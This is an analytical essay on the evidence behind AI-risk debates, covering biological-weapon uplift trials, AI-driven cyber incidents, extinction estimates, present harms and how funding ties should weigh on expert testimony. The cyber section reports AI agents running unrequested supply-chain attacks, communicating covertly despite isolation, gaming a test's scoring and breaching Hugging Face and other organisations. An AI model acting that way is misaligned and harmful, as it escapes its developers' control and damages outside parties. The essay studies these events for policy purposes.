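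In *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic*, Matsakis (November 2023) saw too little evidence so far that chatbots raised the risk of bioterrorism, especially compared with a search engine. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who had interviewed former weapons scientists from the United States and the Soviet Union, told her that a chatbot could not replace hands-on laboratory skill. Rocco Casagrande, whose firm had spent more than 150 hours testing Anthropic's chatbot, came away worried and called the models "a lot more capable than I thought they would be". Anthropic declined to discuss the findings further.

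The public evidence in 2023 favored the critics' position on existing models. Some of the accused had unpublished evidence that may have justified their own concern, but outsiders had little reason to share that concern.

The warnings also differed in strength. Dario Amodei's was mostly a forecast. In July 2023 he told Congress that AI could fill in some of the difficult steps in making a biological weapon, but "incompletely and unreliably". He saw a substantial risk that it would fill in all of them within two to three years unless companies and governments took precautions. Jeff Alstott of RAND made a stronger claim in his Senate testimony that September, because he described what existing models could already do.

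### The tests of early 2024

RAND, Alstott's employer, tested the claim about existing models. Teams planned biological attacks on paper, some with a chatbot and some with only the internet, and experts scored the plans. In its final report, RAND found that the language models of the time "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack. This counts against what Alstott had told the Senate a few months earlier, though it doesn't strictly contradict him, because a model can help a little without measurably changing the risk.

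OpenAI ran a similar test with 100 people, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students. Those who could use GPT-4 as well as the internet gave slightly better answers than those who had only the internet, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

Walsh (2024) compared the two designs in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. With a single scenario, one or two people can score all 100 responses consistently. RAND's use of 15 scenarios makes its results more general but required many experts to judge the responses. Walsh also described a result that complicated RAND's conclusion. Because some teams had struggled to get past the chatbots' safety features, RAND added a group with long experience of language models, whose average score was almost double that of the comparable teams. The high score may reflect what a skilled user can get from a chatbot or just a better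 group, and one extra group is too few to tell which.

These tests addressed Raji's objection, and as she would have expected, people with chatbots did little or no better than people with a search engine. But both tests measured what people could write down, and the experts Matsakis interviewed thought the laboratory work was the harder part.

### The laboratory trial and the newer models

The best evidence on laboratory work comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. For eight weeks the participants worked without instruction on tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the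 companies' safety filters switched off.

Four of the 77 people with chatbots (5.2 percent) finished the core sequence of tasks, as did five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The chatbot group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the gaps was large enough to rule out chance. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean that chatbots lowered the chance of success, to 2.62 times.

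The trial had nine successes, too few to detect a modest effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without chatbots and 40 percent with them. At the rates they observed, they had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is good evidence that mid-2025 chatbots could not turn novices into virus-makers, but poor evidence that they gave no help. Hong and colleagues warned against using it to estimate the worst case, because models and people's skill at using them keep improving. Their funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an association of the AI companies, and the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, neither of which had authority over the design.

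The trial's results partly supported both sides of the 2023 dispute. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single chatbot, which fits Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view that people learn this work by watching and doing it. But more than half of the participants without chatbots grew living cells, a task the researchers had expected to be hard because it relies on hands-on skill. The skill barrier she described may be lower than many experts assumed, at least for some steps.

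The RAND researchers Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that companies have a false sense of security if they rely on the need for hands-on skill as a safeguard. One of their main examples is a Norwegian extremist who carried out complicated chemistry to make an explosive. The case shows that a determined person can acquire such skills, but it involved chemistry, not viruses. He also did it without a modern chatbot, so the example is weaker evidence that AI makes the difference.

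For newer models, most of the public evidence comes from the companies. In 2025 Anthropic added stricter safeguards to its most advanced model because it could "no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with basic scientific training to develop such weapons. This is a much weaker finding than observing that the model gave such help. Anthropic was more definite in June 2026, in its system card (the safety report published with a model) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not reached the company's threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons.

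That finding concerns people who already have money and staff, while the 2023 warnings were mainly about people without either. 1a3orn complained that outsiders could not see the data behind Anthropic's 2023 statements, and the same is true of part of any company's assessment of its own product. Nobody has published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models, so the effect of those models on the people Soice and colleagues worried about is unknown.

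The three-year period in Amodei's forecast ended in July 2026. The trial of mid-2025 models found that AI came nowhere close to filling in every missing step for a novice, and Anthropic's later assessment did not report that level of help either. He was right about the direction, since the companies went from reporting faint signs of risk to reporting significant help for some attackers. But he forecast "a substantial risk" without precautions, which one trial with weak results could hardly refute, and for the same reason it is hard to give him much credit for the forecast.

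### Cyberattacks and systems that exceed their instructions

OpenAI reported in March 2023 that GPT-4 had been ineffective at copying itself and gathering resources without human help. The finding came from the best-known test at the time of whether an AI system could act on its own, which ARC Evals, later an adviser to the British taskforce, ran before the model's release. Warnings about systems escaping control were therefore still forecasts, and when Representative Valerie Foushee dismissed existential risks as science fiction that October, nobody could show her a serious real-world case of an AI system doing so.

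The evidence on AI models taking harmful actions unprompted has changed far more than the evidence on biological risks. In September 2026 the UK AISI, the successor to Rishi Sunak's taskforce, published tests of an early version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, with the filters against hacking switched off. In 29.2 percent of runs the model completed a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that other organisations use. Nobody had asked for the attack, and the targets lay outside the task. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, was 6.3 percent, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

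The whole test took place in a simulation, and OpenAI's public version of Astra refuses advanced hacking requests, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often customers would see such behaviour. But they are measurements, and another laboratory with access to the model could check them.

Real incidents had already occurred by then. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for the public, disclosed an attack on its systems. Four days later OpenAI found that its own agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, had probably been responsible, and it moved to contain them. The agents had been taking a test of their hacking skills. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July.

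METR, a nonprofit that grew out of ARC Evals, published its own account in August, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that OpenAI believed it had isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to learn how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers.

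On 30 July Anthropic disclosed similar incidents, going back to April, in which its models had breached three real organisations during tests that staff had set up wrongly. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that a malicious software package from one model, Mythos 5, had run on 15 systems. By 2 August, when Axios published *AI's manifesto war* (2026), such disclosures had helped turn the industry's competing plans for superintelligence into an urgent dispute in Washington.

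Hugging Face reported the attack on its systems before OpenAI had traced the source. A sceptic could therefore not explain the attack by suspecting AI companies of exaggerating their models' powers, or METR of sharing the outlook of the old ARC Evals. A better objection is that the models were taking hacking tests, so someone had asked them to break into something, and in Anthropic's case human error had left the way out open. But OpenAI had not asked its agents to attack Hugging Face or to organise themselves to do it. It had lost control of its own systems for several days, which the advocates of 2023 had warned could happen to a developer.

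Those advocates deserve some credit for the forecast, but its success does not make up for the evidence they lacked in 2023. They did have some grounds for concern, since AI models were steadily improving and it was difficult to specify exactly what a system should do. That was a reason to build tests, as London did, but a weaker reason to make confident statements about how soon the danger would come. Critics were right to ask for evidence, and few of them had claimed that such an incident was impossible.

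### Extinction

No experiment can test whether AI will cause human extinction, because it has never happened and nobody would be left to report it. Laboratories can only study events that might lead to it. Suresh Venkatasubramanian asked how likely the predicted disasters were, and nobody has yet measured that.

The nearest thing to a survey of expert opinion is the series of international reports chaired by Yoshua Bengio. Contributors have come from both sides of the argument. The 2024 interim edition, the UK government's *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI*, lists Raji in its writing group and Paul Christiano among its senior advisers. The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026 describes wide disagreement among experts about whether AI systems will permanently escape human control. Some consider this implausible, while others think it likely enough to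 deserve attention because the consequences would be so severe. A few of the scenarios that experts take seriously end in extinction. The report's writers judged that the systems of the time lacked the abilities such scenarios require but were improving in relevant ways.

The attack on Hugging Face came five months later, and how much it changes an estimate of extinction risk depends on the probabilities behind that estimate. Suppose that in 2023 someone saw a 20 percent chance that AI systems would soon attack outside computers without being told to, a 5 percent chance that such systems would then escape control for good, and a 10 percent chance that this would end in extinction. The product is one in 1,000. Now that the first step has happened, it rises fivefold to one in 200. But the other two figures are as much guesswork as before, and a person who put either of them at zero has no reason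 to change their estimate. People can therefore agree on every test result and still disagree widely about extinction, as Christiano and his critics did in 2024.

### The evidence on present harms

Some of the strongest evidence on present harms predates the dispute. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' programs for guessing a person's sex from a photograph. The highest error rate for any of the programs was 34.7 percent on darker-skinned women and 0.8 percent on lighter-skinned men. Raji and Buolamwini retested the programs the following year and found that all three companies had reduced the gap. NIST reported in 2019 that many face recognition programs wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones.

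In the same year, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed in *Science* that software used to choose American patients for extra care underestimated how ill Black patients were. The software predicted patients' future costs, and the health system spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same illnesses. Correcting the fault would have raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7 percent to 46.5 percent.

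The harms the critics cited had already happened to identifiable people, anyone with the data could repeat the measurements, and in the case of *Gender Shades* the companies improved their products after the results came out. In 2023 there was no comparable evidence for AI-assisted pandemics, and the critics were right that their evidence was stronger. But strong evidence that a harm exists does not show that it is the largest one, and a government may reasonably spend money on a danger nobody has yet observed, as it does on pandemic vaccines.

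Broader claims about present harms are harder to test. The AI Now Institute contends, based on examples from several sectors, that companies consistently use AI in ways that make ordinary people's lives worse. Even if all the examples are accurate, establishing the general claim would also require counting the cases where AI helped. AI Now, which campaigns against the industry's power, did not set out to count them.

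Janet Haven, who ran the research institute Data & Society, spoke to senators in December 2023 at a closed forum on "doomsday scenarios". According to Data & Society (2023), she told them that the best way to deal with theoretical future risks was to deal with the harms AI was already doing. *Written Statement of Janet Haven* (Haven, 2023), addressed to Chuck Schumer and the three senators working with him, included proposals for enforceable accountability, transparency, civil rights and data protection rules, and the option not to use AI.

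Whether her approach would also reduce catastrophic risk depends on the rule. A duty to test hiring software for racial bias would not have helped stop OpenAI's agents, but a general duty to report failures and take responsibility for the damage would cover both cases. The intrusion at Hugging Face harmed a real company, so by July 2026 at least one of the risks that critics had called speculative was also a present harm.

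## What a funding tie says about whether an argument is sound

OpenAI's agents would have broken into Hugging Face no matter who had funded the warnings of 2023. The June 2023 study of chatbots and pandemics had no comparison group, and it would have been just as weak if a civil rights group had funded it. Reporters who traced grants were still doing useful work, because most people who receive advice about AI cannot check it and have to decide whom to trust.

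### When the origin of a claim matters

A person commits the genetic fallacy by judging a claim true or false because of where it came from, when its origin has no bearing on it. Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy* gives the example of the chemist August Kekulé, who said he discovered the ring shape of the benzene molecule while dreaming of a snake biting its tail. The dream is no reason to accept or reject the ring shape, because chemists could test the idea.

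LibreTexts' *Genetic Fallacy* likewise limits the fallacy to cases where the origin is irrelevant, and sometimes it is relevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the example of industrialists whose own studies find that their factories' pollution is within the legal limits. Rejecting the studies simply because they suit the industrialists would be a mistake, since the studies may be sound. But a neighbour who has no instruments and cannot see the data has only the industrialists' word, and she is right to trust it less than the word of someone with no stake in the result.

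If the owners publish their measurements and methods, they have given her an argument that other people can check without trusting them. An assurance that the air is clean is only testimony, which she has no reason to believe except that the owners say so.

Paul Christiano's estimate of the chance of an AI takeover was testimony, so a listener has to consider his experience, his friends and how he came to be the one giving it. Deborah Raji didn't need to know who had funded the June 2023 study to find its weakness, because the study made an argument.

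Much of what Congress hears mixes claims it can check with claims it has to take on trust. Senators had to take Jeff Alstott's warning about biological attacks largely on trust until RAND published its tests a few months later.

Checking takes skill. A Senate aide cannot repeat a virology experiment, so she has to ask a virologist and again rely on testimony. But once a study is public, she can choose which virologist to ask, including one who would like to prove the study wrong.

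### How much to discount an expert

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford treat the strength of an argument as a matter of probability, using Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising a belief in light of new evidence. Evidence supports a claim to the extent that it is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. An expert's opinion can be evidence, and the theorem gives a way to work out how much a funding tie should reduce its value.

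Suppose a reader thinks a claim about AI risk has a 30 percent chance of being true. Out of 1,000 such claims, 300 would be true and 700 false. Suppose also that an independent expert would affirm 80 percent of the true claims and mistakenly affirm 20 percent of the false ones. The expert would then affirm 240 true claims and 140 false ones, so a claim the expert affirms would have a 240 in 380 chance of being true, or about 63 percent.

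Now suppose a donor has picked the expert from among people who already believe claims of this kind. She affirms 90 percent of the true claims and 70 percent of the false ones, or 270 true and 490 false claims in all. Her support raises the reader's belief only to about 36 percent. If she affirmed every claim, her support would not change the reader's belief.

| Expert | Affirms a true claim | Affirms a false claim | Reader's belief if the expert affirms it | Reader's belief if the expert does not |
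|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 80% | 20% | 63% | 10% |
| Chosen from believers | 90% | 70% | 36% | 12.5% |
| Wholly predictable | 100% | 100% | 30% | Never happens |

The figures are invented, but two points would hold with different ones. The first is that discounting an expert's support doesn't turn it into evidence against the claim. None of the three experts' support takes the reader below the 30 percent she started with. To push her lower, an expert would have to be more likely to affirm a false claim than a true one, which would be strange even in a paid lobbyist. A senator who learns that a donor chose her witness should therefore return to roughly what she thought before he spoke, not become more doubtful than that. Even if David Sacks is right that Anthropic benefits from frightening officials, that doesn't change how large the danger is.

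If an expert whom a donor chose for her beliefs declines to affirm a claim, a reader's confidence in that claim should fall from 30 percent to 12.5 percent, almost as far as if an independent expert had declined. RAND, for example, took Open Philanthropy's money and still published test results that undercut the warnings about chatbots and biological weapons. People who suspected RAND of serving its funder had all the more reason to believe that report.

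In these calculations, the discount comes from how the donor chose the expert, not from payment. Jason Matheny probably didn't owe his views to RAND's grants, but his opinion is still weaker evidence if officials heard it because a donor liked it. How much weaker depends on what others in the field think. If 45 of 50 qualified biologists are worried, a donor who sends Congress a worried one hasn't misled anyone. If only five are, Congress has heard a view few biologists hold and may think it is common. Horizon's 2022 invitation to people who shared its funder's interest in catastrophic risks raises the same problem.

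The error grows when several experts agree. Three independent experts would raise the reader from 30 percent to about 96. Three experts chosen from among believers would raise her only to about 48, and if all three were relying on the same paper, she should stay close to 36. In VentureBeat's *AI and policy leaders debate web of effective altruism in AI security*, a reporter describes learning that three of the people in a story had close ties to the effective altruism community. One was Sella Nevo of RAND, who thought it plausible that AI models would have significant importance for national security within two years. The reporter was right to count the three as fewer than three independent sources, but the government's later testing of models showed that Nevo was right too.

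### How sound studies can add up to a skewed picture

A funder can decide which questions researchers study and which experts officials hear, so even work that contains no mistakes may badly mislead officials. Critics of Open Philanthropy's network therefore don't need to show that anyone lied or did poor work.

Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, built a computer model of the tobacco industry's campaign against the evidence on smoking. In the model, scientists choose between an established treatment that works half the time and a new one that works slightly more often. They test whichever they think is better, share their results with colleagues and revise their beliefs. Policymakers start out sceptical of the new treatment and run no tests. They hear from some of the scientists and from a propagandist, who passes on only the results in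 which the new treatment happened to do badly.

Such results are common when studies are small. If the new treatment works 55 percent of the time, it will fail more often than it succeeds in about a quarter of studies with ten patients, but in fewer than one in a thousand studies with 1,000 patients. In many of the simulations the scientists came to agree on the truth while the policymakers became nearly certain of the opposite, even though every result they saw was genuine. The propagandist did best when the evidence was ambiguous, the studies were small and each policymaker listened to few scientists.

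The evidence on AI and biological weapons in 2023 fits that description fairly well. But the propagandist in the model wants policymakers to believe something false, and nobody has shown that Open Philanthropy wants this. The truth about AI catastrophe is also unknown, so no one can say that lawmakers reached the wrong conclusion about it.

Weatherall and colleagues also discuss "industrial selection", in which a company finds scientists whose methods already tend to favour its product and pays them to do more. In one case, drug companies funded researchers who measured whether certain heart drugs reduced irregular heartbeats, which the drugs did. Other researchers, who counted deaths, later found that the drugs were killing patients. The funded researchers could have been honest, and they might have published the same opinions without the money, though less often.

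Medicine offers the best measurements of how sponsorship affects results. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared studies paid for by drug and device makers with other studies. The manufacturers' studies reached favourable conclusions about 1.34 times as often. The journal version, published under the same title in 2018, reports no difference on most of the standard checks for bias. The manufacturers' studies were better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. A reader checking these studies one at a time would often have found nothing wrong with them.

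Part of the explanation is the choice of research question. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials compared a drug with a placebo, with another of the company's own drugs, or with a different dose of the same drug. Even a flawless trial of this kind doesn't show whether a competitor's drug works better.

Adding other funders may help, but less than one might hope. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that 92.1 percent of the trials funded by industry alone favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80.1 percent of those funded by industry and others together. Some of the gap may not be due to bias, since a company may be more willing to fund a whole trial when it is confident of the result.

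The pattern does not hold everywhere. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes*, a review of 67 trials of additives in infant formula, found no significant link between the funder and the conclusion. Of the 40 trials sponsored by companies, 32 were positive, compared with seven of the 11 independent ones. With so few independent trials, the review could easily have missed a real difference. Researchers also disagree about whether industry money distorts which topics university researchers study. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* notes that much of the work on that question relies on interviews, and scientists may not notice what has influenced them.

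### Nancy Connell's account

In the dispute over AI policy, the claim closest to these findings came from Nancy Connell, who said the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had pressed its researchers toward work on catastrophic risks to please Open Philanthropy. The centre denied working on existential risks and said its interest in large-scale threats predated the grants.

Both accounts are testimony, and neither witness is neutral. Connell had left the centre and disliked effective altruism, while the centre had an interest in keeping a major donor. The grant itself is documented. In January 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended $16 million over three years, its largest grant in biosecurity up to then. The money was for general costs and an initiative on the "global catastrophic risks" of pandemic pathogens.

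The record supports Connell's claim that the funder wanted work on catastrophes and would pay for it, but it doesn't show that anyone put pressure on researchers. The centre coined the term "global catastrophic biological risks", so it may have persuaded its funder of the idea, not the other way round. The general support could also have paid for work on ordinary outbreaks. As with CSET, only a comparison with a similar centre that had no such donor could show whether the money changed the centre's priorities, and Politico reported no such comparison.

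Even if Connell was right, every paper the centre published on catastrophic pandemics could still be correct. The loss would be the papers its staff did not write on other subjects. An anonymous researcher made a similar complaint to Politico about Washington as a whole, saying that policymakers had "skipped entirely" the research into whether there is a risk in the first place. RAND and OpenAI carried out such research on biological weapons soon afterwards, which answers part of the complaint, but Biden had already signed the executive order by then.

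### The same standard for companies and critics

The propagandist in the model is based on the tobacco companies, which wanted the public to doubt a real harm. An AI company that tells Congress its products are safe is therefore more like them than a foundation that warns of danger is. Five AI companies were helping to pay for Senate fellows in 2023, and a memo from one of those fellows should be discounted at least as much as a Horizon fellow's memo.

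Company ties appear to be common in the neighbouring field of social media research. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 articles in leading journals. In 49 percent of them, at least one author had recently worked with, worked for or taken money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, but only 20 percent disclosed such a tie. Of the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42 percent had one.

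Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that authors with industry ties were overrepresented in research on why users share misinformation and scarce in research on how platforms work, a subject more awkward for the companies. They could not show that money had caused the difference, and they defined ties broadly, counting an article if one of its authors had written a paper with a company employee. Still, articles with ties received about twice as much attention, including in policy documents.

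Companies also control the evidence. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a situation in which only oil and gas companies had data on how fossil fuels affect the climate. The comparison applies equally to Anthropic's alarming reports about its own models and to a competitor's reassuring ones.

Critics of the network had funders too. In 2023 Raji held a fellowship from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and promotes open-source software. Licensing could have restricted open-source AI, so a strict reader would give less weight to her forecast that it would entrench the largest companies, and to Alstott's forecasts about pandemics. The same reader would have no need to discount her objection to the June 2023 study, because anyone could check that objection.

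*Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023) cites two pieces of research on the field where many of the critics work. One argued that industry funding of digital rights groups can lead them to misrepresent the public's interests. The other found conflicts of interest in peer review at the main academic conference on fairness in computing and attributed them to corporate influence.

Samuel Hammond, who defended the effective altruists' sincerity, called their opponents "an ecosystem of astroturfed activists" and pointed to billions of dollars behind "woke" politics. He was making the same inference from funding that the critics had made about his allies, but with weaker evidence, since he named no grant to any critic. Even if he had named one, it would not have changed the error rates that Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru measured in face analysis programs.

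Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy asked critics to "weigh the arguments, not dismiss them". He had an obvious interest in saying so, but he was right. In the same statement, though, he appealed to expert opinion, writing that a broad set of experts now recognised the existential risks of AI. Open Philanthropy had funded some of those experts, including those at a Berkeley research centre that received $5.5 million in 2016 and another $11 million later. A fair count would leave them out and keep people such as Geoffrey Hinton, whose opinion nobody has traced to a grant.

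Conservatives who now worry about AI have faced the same kind of scrutiny. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reports that the campaign group Humans First grew from a project of the Center for AI Safety, with early funding from Open Philanthropy. This is useful to someone who took the group for a spontaneous conservative movement, but it has no bearing on whether the group is right that technology billionaires want to develop dangerous AI without restraint.

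Philanthropic and commercial ties are still not equivalent. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* argues that everyone brings beliefs and experiences to research, whereas a sponsor's money acts as "a megaphone" for one set of interests. On that view, a Horizon fellow's fear of AI catastrophe is not a conflict of interest. But a foundation's money can also amplify one set of views, and Open Philanthropy funded a great many people who agreed with it. The sensible response is to allow for that amplification without assuming that the people funded are corrupt.

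### What a congressional office could do

An office can first ask for more disclosure than the rules require, starting with who funds the organisation that pays a fellow. It can also ask what part those donors played in the work. *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study* recommends that journals make authors report both a sponsor's funding and its role in conducting the research and writing the paper. For a think tank's draft bill, this would mean asking whether the funder suggested the subject or saw the text.

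The social media research is a reason not to rely on people to volunteer their ties. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (2020) adds that disclosure can have negative effects. One likely effect is that an aide who sees an unwelcome donor's name stops reading, which would be the genetic fallacy again.

Recusal works best for financial ties. A fellow who has just left OpenAI should not draft a licensing bill, though he can explain to colleagues how a model works. Someone other than the fellow should apply the recusal rule. Journals expect editors to recuse themselves from their collaborators' papers, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that 11 percent of the papers handled by editors with industry ties were by those editors' current or recent co-authors.

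Offices should also consult more people, since policymakers in the tobacco model were harder to mislead when they listened to more scientists. Inviting one expert from each side is a poor substitute. When Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist with a journalist who always reported one result for each side, policymakers reached the truth more slowly than if the journalist had picked two results at random. Offices should instead ask how opinion is spread across the whole field, which the international reports chaired by Yoshua Bengio are an attempt to describe, and count several experts with the same funder or original source as little more than one.

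When a vote depends on a particular claim, an aide should check the claim itself. She can ask for the original study, find out what the researchers compared their results with, and ask the fellow who recommended it what evidence would change his mind. She can also follow the footnotes, as the blogger 1a3orn did with the claims about biological weapons. If the subject is too technical, she can ask the Government Accountability Office's science and technology team, whose staff aren't paid by a foundation or an AI company.
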